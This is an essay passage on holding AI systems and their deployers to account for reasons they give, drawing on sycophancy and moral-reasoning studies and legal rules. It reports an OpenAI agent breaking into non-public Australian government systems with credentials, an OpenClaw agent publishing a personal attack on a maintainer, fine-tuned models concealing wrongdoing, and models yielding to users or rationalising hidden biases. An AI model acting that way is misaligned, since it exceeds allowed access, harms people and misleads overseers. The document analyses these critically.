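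These are small models, but Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger ones. They added a suggested answer to difficult multiple-choice questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and the trustworthy source's 27 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 per cent of the time. Opus thus deferred to the user far less often than Sonnet did, but it also seldom followed the trustworthy source. A model with good grounds for its own answer needn't follow every textbook, but half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, so Opus must have rejected many corrections that it should have accepted.

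Models seem to accept users' false claims because they treat any assertion as evidence and give unsupported ones too much weight, rather than to please the user. Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the models followed the user's false claims about as often as before. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's. In two small models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 of the weights that contributed most to yielding. The models then deferred less to users but also followed reliable sources less, while their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

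If so, the tenant did well to mention her midwife. But the assistant has only her word for what the midwife said. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned a certain answer influenced most of the models nearly as much as a result from the tool itself. Someone could therefore get much the same effect by inventing a midwife. A human clerk can be fooled in the same way, though he could call the midwife to check.

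Models also give way more readily when they cannot check the claim. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models with their reasoning switched off. A user asked a question, then pushed a particular answer for three more turns. By the last turn, the models had adopted a false answer to a simple factual question in 1.3 per cent of conversations. With logic puzzles, they gave way in 6.4 per cent of conversations when a single clue refuted the user's answer, and in 29.7 per cent when refuting it required combining at least four clues. When the user wanted support for a personal choice, the models provided it in 77 per cent of conversations.

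On the harder puzzles, the models gave way in 35.5 per cent of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and in 3.5 per cent when they could. Two of the models were retested with as much reasoning as their makers allow, and their rates on those puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent to zero. So much of the apparent weakness under pressure is a model deferring to a confident user about something it can't work out. This may also help explain why Claude Sonnet 5, which was among the eight, did so badly in the other study, where the questions were hard and the researchers had picked the most plausible wrong answers.

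In the boiler case, the tenant can decide whether she would rather have an engineer tonight, and the assistant would do no harm by going along with her. But whether thirteen degrees is too cold for a newborn isn't up to her, and the assistant should look that up before it agrees or disagrees.

Yang and colleagues also varied how the user pushed. Plain repetition succeeded in 15 per cent of conversations, and fallacies and emotional appeals did slightly worse. None of these variations gave the models a good argument, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to one. *SWAY* (2026) offers some evidence on that. It had a model reason step by step about 100 debatable questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking. The model agreed with a position more often when given evidence for it and less often when given evidence against it. So a model can sometimes resist pressure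 and still follow evidence.

Models may be worse at telling good challenges from bad ones when the question is moral. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models accepted this hint 40.2 per cent of the time when it would correct a mistake and 31.8 per cent when it would introduce one. On moral questions the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent, so the models followed good and bad hints about equally often. They followed both kinds more often when asked to reason first and less often when told to judge independently.

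The moral half of the experiment is weak, though the result looks worrying. Each question had two possible answers, and the models chose the benchmark's preferred one 50.3 per cent of the time before they received any hint. If their answers bore no relation to the benchmark's, they could not tell which hints would help. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the study, scored only 48.6 per cent, which may reflect how the researchers set the questions more than its moral judgement.

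All these experiments measure whether a model changes its answer, not how it explains the change. According to *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models that give in to a user's rebuttal seldom apologise. They "warp or discard their original reasoning" to fit what the user said. If an assistant did this, the tenant would still get her engineer, but the next family would have no admission of error to cite. The study also found that a casual, confident rebuttal sometimes persuaded models more than a detailed one did.

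### A single conversation under pressure

It is much harder to tell whether a model has given anything up when it keeps its answer and changes the wording than when it changes the answer. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* examines this problem in one short conversation with Claude Sonnet from November 2025. Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read the reply as a set of commitments in Brandom's sense. Claude held that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", and that they carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that governments should regulate AI companions rather than ban them.

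Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider, using the stronger phrases "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude granted that these were serious problems, but said they only strengthened the case for regulation, as with social media and gaming. Muhammad thinks Claude should have revised its position further. He argues that if companies manipulate lonely people into using a product, their use of it is no longer clearly a free choice, and that Claude never explained why such exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban. The complaint is fair, because Claude had accepted his description. But the new phrases added no evidence, and a model that changed its policy whenever someone described the same facts more harshly would be giving way to pressure.

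In his second probe, Muhammad told Claude to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude replied that this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims and make prohibition easier to defend. But it kept to phrases such as "if the data showed" and never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would involve without making one.

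The verdict seems harsh, since he had only asked Claude to suppose the studies existed. Claude had no reason to believe they did, and a careful person would also have answered with an "if". A better test would be to give the model a real study that refutes something it has said and see whether it retracts the claim.

Muhammad considers the objection that people would fail his test too. If they were asked for a quick opinion and then pressed, many would adopt the new vocabulary, hedge about the new evidence and keep their conclusion. He replies that a person's failure is a lapse within a practice that can repair it. Her friends can remind her next week of what she said, and she can treat the correction as binding from then on, whereas nothing comparable binds Claude. This may be right, but it makes the conversation almost irrelevant to his conclusion. Even if Claude had plainly withdrawn its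 claim, nothing would have bound it to that withdrawal the next week, and Muhammad would presumably have had to reach the same conclusion.

### Testing nine models on their own arguments

A single conversation is also a small sample, and moral questions rarely have an agreed answer to check a model against. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) separates moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An article from UAB, a co-author's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which people should want evidence of competence before they rely on a model.

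The main obstacle is that a model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning from its training data without reasoning about the case, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two further difficulties they raise: moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks without having a settled one. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers should assess the quality and consistency of a model's moral reasoning, because reasonable people disagree about which verdicts are correct.

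Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested this idea experimentally in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They asked nine models what to do in 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection. For each dilemma, they tested the model's reasoning before the verdict separately from its stated justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, classified each text by its main type of argument, using a catalogue by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues. Each type comes with critical questions about the points where such an argument tends to go wrong. For example, if the housing assistant argued that the boiler could wait because nobody would come to harm, that would be an argument from consequences. The critical questions would be how likely those consequences are and whether there are others to consider. The judge adapted the questions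 to the dilemma, and the model had to answer them.

Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then scored the answers on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the model's claims were reasonable to believe, whether they bore on the conclusion, and whether together they gave enough reason to accept it. The judges applied these criteria to each answer and to the defence as a whole, and counted a failure if any criterion got the lowest mark. Since the questions depend on the argument a model has chosen, an appeal to a rule and an appeal to outcomes can both do well. The judges produced 6,778 scorings of 3,389 defences, and found a failure in 18.2 per cent of them.

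| Model | Scorings with a failure | Steadiness of position (0 to 1) | Same type of argument before and after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Reasoning not readable |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
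| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |

The models nearly always said relevant things and usually said reasonable ones. When they failed, they gave too little support for their conclusions. This was mostly not a matter of length, since defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, but the weak ones contained about 50 per cent more words like "might" and "perhaps". The judges found that a model had contradicted itself or abandoned its argument in only 2.1 per cent of scorings, and in 9.3 per cent for the least steady model. More often, that model hedged or weakened its original position, which the judges found in three quarters of its scorings.

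Henselmans and colleagues see in the hedging a pattern that Walton and Erik Krabbe complained about, where a speaker makes discussion pointless by avoiding commitment whenever a difficulty comes up. But their scores don't distinguish evasion from honesty. A good critical question may show that an argument holds only in some circumstances, and a model that then says so has improved the argument. The researchers also searched for open concessions, using phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", and found none in 96.7 per cent of the defences. So the hedging models seldom conceded openly, but we can't tell how often they should have. For the same reason, GPT-5.4's 1.0 per cent may reflect good arguments or a refusal to revise them.

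Henselmans and colleagues also point out that the experiment took its dilemmas from a benchmark, so nobody with anything at stake was asking the questions, and that its scoring favoured models that kept to their positions. When a speaker owes a justification to someone who is affected by the decision and can accept or reject that justification, a concession can be a proper step towards agreement. If the housing assistant replied to the tenant by admitting that it had been wrong about the newborn, it might score lower for steadiness, even though she was asking for that admission. They call for tests that include an affected person in the conversation and count a warranted concession as competence and a sycophantic one as a failure.

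The figures for the two worst models, Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6, should be read with caution. Llama often ignored the required format, so its scores partly reflect the resulting confusion. Claude was one of the models tested, one of the two scorers, and the only judge that chose the critical questions. GPT-5.4, the other scorer and also a tested model, found about as many of Claude's defences insufficient overall as Claude did, which suggests that Claude's result isn't just due to scoring itself harshly. But for 29 per cent of Claude's defences, compared with 0.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's, the two judges disagreed about whether there had been a failure, and people had to settle those disagreements.

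### Verdicts that depend on the wording

A model can defend a verdict well and still reach the opposite verdict when someone rewords the question. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested this with the same nine models. Each model played an AI agent that had to act or hold back in one of three situations. In the first, it monitored a chemical plant with a developing leak and had been told to wait for legal review. In the second, it could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asked how a financial company used her data, and the agent had been told to send her to the privacy policy. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation at five levels of seriousness and ran every version 100 times.

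Paraphrasing should make no difference, but at one level of seriousness Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, a gap of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. The models often responded sensibly to changes that did matter, so they weren't simply erratic. As the price of the elderly customer's plan rose from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, the rate at which Claude recommended it fell from 96 per cent to 2 per cent.

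Libert and colleagues also ran versions with extra information that settled the matter. In the data case, the legal team told the agent that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. Claude sometimes insisted on giving her the details from the documents anyway, keeping to its firm commitment to openness after the reasons for it no longer held. GPT-5.4 handled all the settled versions of this case correctly, though it was unreliable in the unsettled ones.

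The researchers combined stability under paraphrase with three other measures: whether a model responded consistently as the stakes rose, whether it avoided tossing a coin, and whether it took the better option once the matter was settled. On this combined score, from 0 to 1, Kimi K2.6 came first with 0.75. GPT-5.4, which had been the best of the nine at defending its arguments, came last with 0.53. The two experiments used different dilemmas, and three scripted situations with a single decision in each are too few to rank models. Still, the results suggest that defending a verdict well is a different ability from reaching one consistently.

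Models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas are similarly unstable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen reports on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9 per cent of cases, the verdict stayed the same after small changes of wording but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since who tells a story can affect how far we trust it.

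A model can become more consistent without becoming more independent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model on moral argument made it less likely to change its verdict when the options were reordered, with reversals falling from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5 per cent of cases instead of 5.2. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, cut reversals to 2.1 per cent and made the model less likely to side with whichever party was telling the story.

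### Reasons that come after the decision

If a slightly different wording of the tenant's message would have brought an engineer that night, the mild forecast can't fully explain why nobody came. Henselmans and colleagues found a smaller mismatch between models' reasoning before a verdict and the justifications they gave afterwards. The type of argument stayed the same in 58 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications, perhaps because outcomes are easier to explain to a reader than values. The justifications were also slightly harder to defend.

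This evidence is suggestive at best. A single judge classified every argument, and may not have done so consistently. Claude and Gemini supplied only summaries of their reasoning, and the models could see that reasoning again when they defended it, which may have helped them. Neither the reasoning nor the defence necessarily reports what produced the verdict. The researchers note that earlier experiments showed that a model can rationalise a bias planted in the prompt without mentioning it in its visible reasoning.

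It isn't obvious how much it matters if a model finds its reasons after reaching its answer, because people do this too. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people reach many of their judgements intuitively and find reasons afterwards, largely to justify themselves and persuade others. We still hold them to those reasons. Suppose a manager hires someone because he liked her at the interview, then tells his colleagues that he chose her for her experience with spreadsheets. If he turns down a candidate with more of that experience next month, they can ask him why it didn't count this time. He must either apply his reason to the new candidate or admit that it wasn't a good one, even though he only thought of it after the first interview.

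The same reply can work for a model if the reason it states guides what it does next. The tenant could test this by telling the assistant that the forecast now has nights falling to minus five. If the assistant brings the visit forward, it is treating the weather as a reason, whatever produced its original explanation. If it keeps to six days and now explains that the engineers are busy, the forecast was not guiding its decision. A model can pass this test within one conversation, while its earlier explanation is still available to it.

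Colleagues do much to hold people to their reasons. They can do this with a hiring manager because the manager remembers, wants to keep their respect and will be hiring again. Without such pressures, there is no limit to how many reasons can be produced after the fact. Colleagues would soon stop giving the benefit of the doubt to a manager who found a new reason for each rejection. A language model can produce new reasons faster than anyone, and each may sound as plausible as the last.

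The comparison with people shows that a reason can bind a speaker even if it didn't cause her decision, but not that everything that produces such reasons is bound by them. The manager was already someone his colleagues could hold to his word, and proponents of the participant view dispute that a model can be held to its word in this way. So the reply defeats only the objection that a model's reasons came too late to have caused its decision.

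It fails completely where the person needs to know what decided her case. If the manager rejected a candidate because of her accent but told her that she lacked experience, she might spend a year gaining experience and be rejected again. Binding him to what he had said wouldn't help her, because she needed to know the real reason to challenge it. The tenant is in the same position if the line about callouts decided her case. She may win the argument about the forecast, but the line would still make the assistant more likely to choose a late visit for the next tenant and give some other reason for it.

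## Whether developers and deployers can answer for reasons they did not write

The tenant can't see the line about callouts, so she depends on the housing association to tell her about it. The association may not be able to tell her much more, because nobody there wrote the sentence about the mild forecast or decided that eight degrees was warm enough for a family without heating. The association could compensate her, as Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt, and still know no more than she does about where the reason came from.

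Recent argument in Washington has been largely about compensation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said that companies should pay when their AI products harm people, as other manufacturers do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Chris Painter, president of the model-testing organisation METR, told the same hearing that AI agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If both men are right, companies will pay for conduct that nobody on their staff watched. A court can order payment without knowing why a model did what it did, because it can look at how careful the company was. At a panel covered by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron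 Rieke said that lawyers will pursue companies rather than their models.

A company that answers for a reason has to do more than pay. It has to find out, as far as anyone can, what led the model to give the reason, and decide whether it endorses the reason. It can do either without the other. The repairs manager could read the sentence about the forecast, think about newborns and reject it within a minute, with no idea how the model came to write it. An engineer could trace the sentence to the line about callouts without deciding whether the company should endorse it. Deciding can also take a lot of work, because the assistant may give reasons to hundreds of tenants a week, and someone has to read each reason to endorse or reject it.

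### Tracing a reason to training or to a prompt

The experiments in *Follow the Norm* were about tracing. The researchers took short rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a dataset that drew on Reddit forums, and had GPT-5 mini write a cynical opposite for each, justifying behaviour as self-protection or reputation management. They then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open-weight models (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B), one on the original rules and one on the cynical ones. The training was light, with 2,894 examples and a small set of new weights added to the unchanged originals.

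Each version then faced 100 dilemmas based on two plots. In one, a personal assistant finds out something that its user is hiding from a partner, such as an addiction. In the other, an office system finds that an unqualified person got a post through favouritism. The model had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the fact, and give its rationale. It did this under three system prompts. In the first, which was neutral, it was told only to make a choice and give a rationale. In the second, it was told to be honest and expose cheats. In the third, it was told to be loyal to the user and preserve itself, and was allowed to lie.

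Two researchers sorted a sample of the rationales without knowing which version had produced them. Under the neutral prompt, 40 per cent of the original LLaMA's sampled rationales cited rules or professional boundaries, and another 40 per cent cited moral principles. After the cynical training, 85 per cent cited self-interest. The model's choice of actions also changed. In one case, an auditing system had information that executives had intervened to protect a suspicious account. The original LLaMA chose to reveal this, while the cynical version chose to say that the investigation had found nothing, citing the risk to the company's reputation.

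The samples were small, with about 20 rationales for each combination of version and prompt, so 85 per cent means 17 rationales. Qwen changed much less, and still cited moral principles about 70 per cent of the time after the cynical training. Pixtral's rationales were often too muddled to classify, even before any training. The paper is also inconsistent about which action was right. It first presents concealment as the safe choice in the dilemmas, because it protects the user's privacy, but later treats it as the sign of a misaligned model. The change in the reasons is therefore better evidence than any judgement of the actions.

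System prompts could override the training. With the honesty prompt, every sampled LLaMA rationale appealed to moral principles, even those from the version with cynical training. With the loyalty prompt, the original LLaMA, which had no such training, cited self-interest 85 per cent of the time.

Training produced the same figure, which limits what an auditor can learn from reading a rationale. A self-serving reason might come from whoever trained the model or from whoever wrote the prompt. The source of a respectable reason is just as unclear, because the honesty prompt got respectable reasons out of a badly trained model. A deployer with a good prompt could go for months without noticing that a developer had sold it a badly trained model, and find out only when someone shortened the prompt.

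The wording gives an auditor a little more evidence. The word "reputation" appeared 1,303 times in the cynical training examples, and the phrase "protect reputation" appeared in nearly a tenth of the cynical LLaMA's outputs in norm-breaking contexts. Across a fixed list of such words, frequency in the training data correlated with frequency in the outputs at 0.81 to 0.90. But a single model had written all the cynical examples, and they were more than twice as long as the ordinary ones. The paper acknowledges that the models may have learned a style along with, or instead of, a norm.

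Bad reasons were also often consistent with the actions they supported. In a separate test on 1,819 everyday situations, the models had to write a rule and an action that followed from it, and two other models judged the results. After the cynical training, 63.4 per cent of LLaMA's answers went against the accepted norm while the rule and the action still matched, up from 8.3 per cent. The judges often disagreed about whether a rule and an action matched, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Training on the ordinary rules also reduced the share of answers that were both correct and consistent, from 90.3 to 67.4 per cent, which suggests that a deployer could make a model's reasons worse while trying to improve them.

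An ombudsman's auditor who wants to know where the mild forecast came from could replay the tenant's conversation many times, with and without the line about callouts. If the assistant cites the weather less often without the line, the association's prompt contributed. If nothing changes, she could compare the model with a version from before some piece of training, provided the developer lets her. She would need the saved conversation, the prompt as it stood in November and the exact model running then. *Follow the Norm* recommends keeping such records. It also recommends treating rationales as testimony that a forum can assess, with the AI system as a "proxy actor" in an audit. Testimony seems the wrong comparison, because the same rationale in these experiments can have two different causes, and the auditor learns which one it is by running tests.

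### Many hands

An auditor can replay a conversation only if somebody has kept it and is required to hand it over. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that under some arrangements nobody can answer for an AI system, however hard people try, which they call constitutive unaccountability. Two of them, Long Hoang Nguyen and Ali Sunyaev, also worked on *Follow the Norm*, which gives a much more hopeful view of audits.

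Nguyen and colleagues start from the idea that being accountable is a status, like being a company director. A person becomes a director only when an institution appoints them, however much they know about business, and the institution appoints people it expects to be able to do the job. Similarly, someone has to hold the position of justifying what happened, submitting to judgement and facing the consequences. If nobody in an arrangement can do that, there is no one to ask for reasons. Using 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they list 20 conditions that can lead to this situation.

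Their list divides Nissenbaum's problem of many hands into four conditions. The first four rows of the table apply these to the boiler case, and the remaining rows apply some of the list's other conditions.

| Obstacle | In the boiler case | What better records would do |
|---|---|---|
| Many people in one organisation | The repairs team, the IT staff and the finance office each think that another of them approved the line about callouts | Remove most of the problem, if they name who approved it |
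| Several organisations | The association blames the AI company, which points to its terms of use | Show whose part failed, but leave the contracts as they are |
| Agents that start other agents | The assistant passes the booking to a scheduling agent, which consults a third | Help only if every agent has a registered operator and keeps a log |
| Market power | The AI company won't tell a small landlord how it trained the model | Nothing, while the landlord can't see them |
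| Responsibility without authority | The repairs manager is in charge of the assistant but can't edit its prompt | Nothing, until the association gives the manager access |
| Opacity | Nobody can say why the weights turned this conversation into this reason | Show what went in and what came out, and allow replays |
| A system that can't bear consequences | The assistant apologises and loses nothing | Nothing |

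The row about several organisations describes a familiar excuse. One engineer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." Even if a log showed that the component was at fault, the supplier could still refuse to talk to the tenant, and the association could still use the supplier as an excuse.

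Nguyen and colleagues sort their conditions by how hard they are to remove. Existing measures can deal with three, including confusion inside a single organisation. Ten would need new arrangements, such as different liability rules, and companies that benefit from the current arrangements may resist the change. Only three are impossible to remove, and all concern the AI system itself. It isn't a natural person, it can't experience punishment or remorse, and granting it legal personality wouldn't change that. The remaining four fall between these classes.

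This makes the conclusion weaker than the paper's title suggests. The three impossible conditions show that the assistant can't take the association's place as the party who answers. Most people who think that a company speaks through its model would agree. None of the three prevents the association from answering, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the law could make people liable regardless of fault, or restrict where organisations may use such systems. Part of the argument is also true by definition, because they hold that no effort can produce accountability while the arrangement stays as it is, and appointing someone to answer changes the arrangement.

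They seem too optimistic about opacity, which they count among the conditions that organisations can already deal with through documentation, disclosure and methods of explanation. With a language model, the association would learn from those measures what information the assistant had when it cited the weather, but it might not learn why the assistant cited the weather rather than, say, the engineers' holidays.

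Their main example is OpenClaw, open-source software that lets anyone run an AI agent on a personal computer. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own blog and accounts, and presented itself as a coding specialist. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting changes to other projects.

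Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. They acknowledge that the count may partly reflect their choice of example, since they consider OpenClaw the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind. If agents had to carry a registered operator's name, the maintainer would have known on the first day whom to ask. The tenant's case is easier because she already knows who her landlord is.

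Another interviewee, a professor of computer science, said that if a dog bites you, you sue the owner, not the dog. The comparison works for compensation, but it doesn't cover who should defend the reasons given, because a dog gives none. The housing association put an assistant on its website that gives reasons, and it invited its tenants to act on them.

### What European law requires

European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation, which would help the tenant if she rented in Vienna. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her too great a risk. To find out how the assessment worked, she relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information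 about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The Court held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might meet its duty by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency wants to protect a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much of it she may see.

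This right applies to decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Six November days without heating could well be serious enough for a family with a newborn. But if a clerk properly reviewed every booking before confirming it, the software would no longer be deciding on its own, and the right might not apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if people are involved. A person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who is eligible for essential public services. Scheduling boiler repairs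 isn't obviously among them, though it might come close when a landlord provides housing on a city's behalf.

The right in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay concerns the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right arguably already exists formally. But it depends on the classification, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

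The assistant's statement about the mild forecast would probably fail the Court's test. The test concerns what the system actually did with the tenant's data, and a model's stated justification may not match its earlier reasoning. Giving her a copy of the reply would only repeat what she has already read. The association could do better by rerunning the case with the first message edited to mention the newborn, and telling her what changed. That is close to the comparison the Court suggested, and it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. This would be messier than with a credit score, where changing one entry gives one new result. Because a language model's replies vary, the association might have to tell her that the assistant offered a same-day visit in 41 of 50 runs.

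Under Article 86, the assistant's stated reason might form part of the explanation the association owes the tenant. Suppose a member of staff read that reason, found it convincing and confirmed the booking because of it. The mild forecast would then be a main element of the decision, whatever had led the model to write it, and the association would be reporting its own employee's reason. It would still have to describe the assistant's role, and it couldn't meet its duty by telling the tenant to ask the assistant.

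Neither right entitles her to a defence of the decision. The association could comply with the law by explaining, accurately and in plain words, that its assistant favours late visits because callouts are expensive. The Court linked the right to a person's ability to contest the decision, so the explanation should give her something she can use to do so. But she would have to bring the challenge herself, through a complaint or in court.

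### OpenAI before an Australian committee

Parliaments can demand more than an explanation. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI to answer questions about an action one of the company's agents had taken without instructions.

According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had given a model in internal training and evaluation the harmless task of finding out how much public money was spent on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it broke into non-public parts of a government system, where it ran commands, consulted internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

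The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). When the committee asked why this had taken so long, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical situation and looked for technical contacts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough, and said that OpenAI would in future notify people even when it had only partial information.

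OpenAI did answer for the delay. Its staff had reasons for waiting, and someone senior stated them in public, heard the objections, gave up those reasons and announced a different practice.

Kwon said much less about the agent's conduct. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports him saying that the models had reached the government's websites in ways nobody had directed. He also called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". They were accidental in that nobody at OpenAI had meant them to happen, but the agent ran commands and consulted credentials to find a statistic, and those steps were hardly accidental. Information Age's account of the hearing includes no explanation from Kwon of why the agent broke in instead of reporting that the figures weren't available. It also doesn't record him saying whether OpenAI had broken Australian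 law, which the government was still considering.

Kwon may not have known why the agent acted as it did. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models to help look for similar incidents. The company found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The evidence had apparently existed for weeks before anybody looked at it, so better records would have made little difference unless someone read them. Kwon also agreed that the breach of the Medicare portal might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. The committee could question the company only because the company had disclosed the breach itself. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both said they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents.

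Unlike the housing association, which has to answer for a sentence, Kwon had to answer for an action, because the agent never gave the Australian government a reason for what it did. Still, the hearing suggests that a company can disavow what its agent did without being able to explain it. Kwon said that the breach should not have happened, and he didn't need to know the cause to say so. The missing explanation matters more for preventing another breach, because a company that doesn't know why an agent broke in can't be sure which change would stop it from happening again. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, which is sensible for a company that can't yet be sure the cause is gone.

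### A certificate for each claim

Kwon had to account for the agent months after the event. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, wants the grounds to be available before a system makes a claim. His rule for high-stakes settings, also stated in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, is that a system may make a flat claim only with a certificate that others can contest. Without one, it must return "Undetermined".

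The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that a mathematical statement is true only once somebody has proved it. Most mathematicians would say that the digit 7 either appears infinitely often in the decimals of π or doesn't. Brouwer refused to say so, because nobody has proved either alternative. Jülich takes from this a rule about speaking, that a system should make no claim in either direction without a proof or something like it, but he doesn't apply Brouwer's view of truth to boilers. "Undetermined" therefore describes what the system is entitled to say and leaves open what is true.

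A certificate has an internal part and a public part. The internal part is a calculation that somebody can check, for instance one showing that a quantity must lie between two bounds. The public part consists of records that people can verify, with a statement of where they came from, which cases they cover and how to contest them. If the calculation places the quantity between a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$, and the threshold is $\tau$, the system's answer is

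$$
\text{status} =
\begin{cases}
\text{Asserted} & \text{if } \ell \ge \tau \\
\text{Denied} & \text{if } u < \tau \\
\text{Undetermined} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

For the tenant, the claim might be that her baby's bedroom will stay at sixteen degrees or more for the six days until the engineer comes. The threshold is then the midwife's figure, and the quantity is the room's lowest temperature over those six days. The bounds in the table are invented.

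| What is on record | Bounds, in degrees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast and the building's insulation | 12 to 17 | Undetermined |
| The same, with the tenant's reading of 13 | 10 to 13 | Denied |
| Electric heaters delivered, and a sensor reading of 19 | 17 to 20 | Asserted |

In the first row, the mild forecast isn't enough for the assistant to say that the repair can wait. It would have to return "Undetermined" with a code for the missing information, here the room's temperature. The tenant's reading then establishes that the repair can't wait. A more precise calculation from the same information couldn't reverse that result, but new information can, as it does once the heaters arrive.

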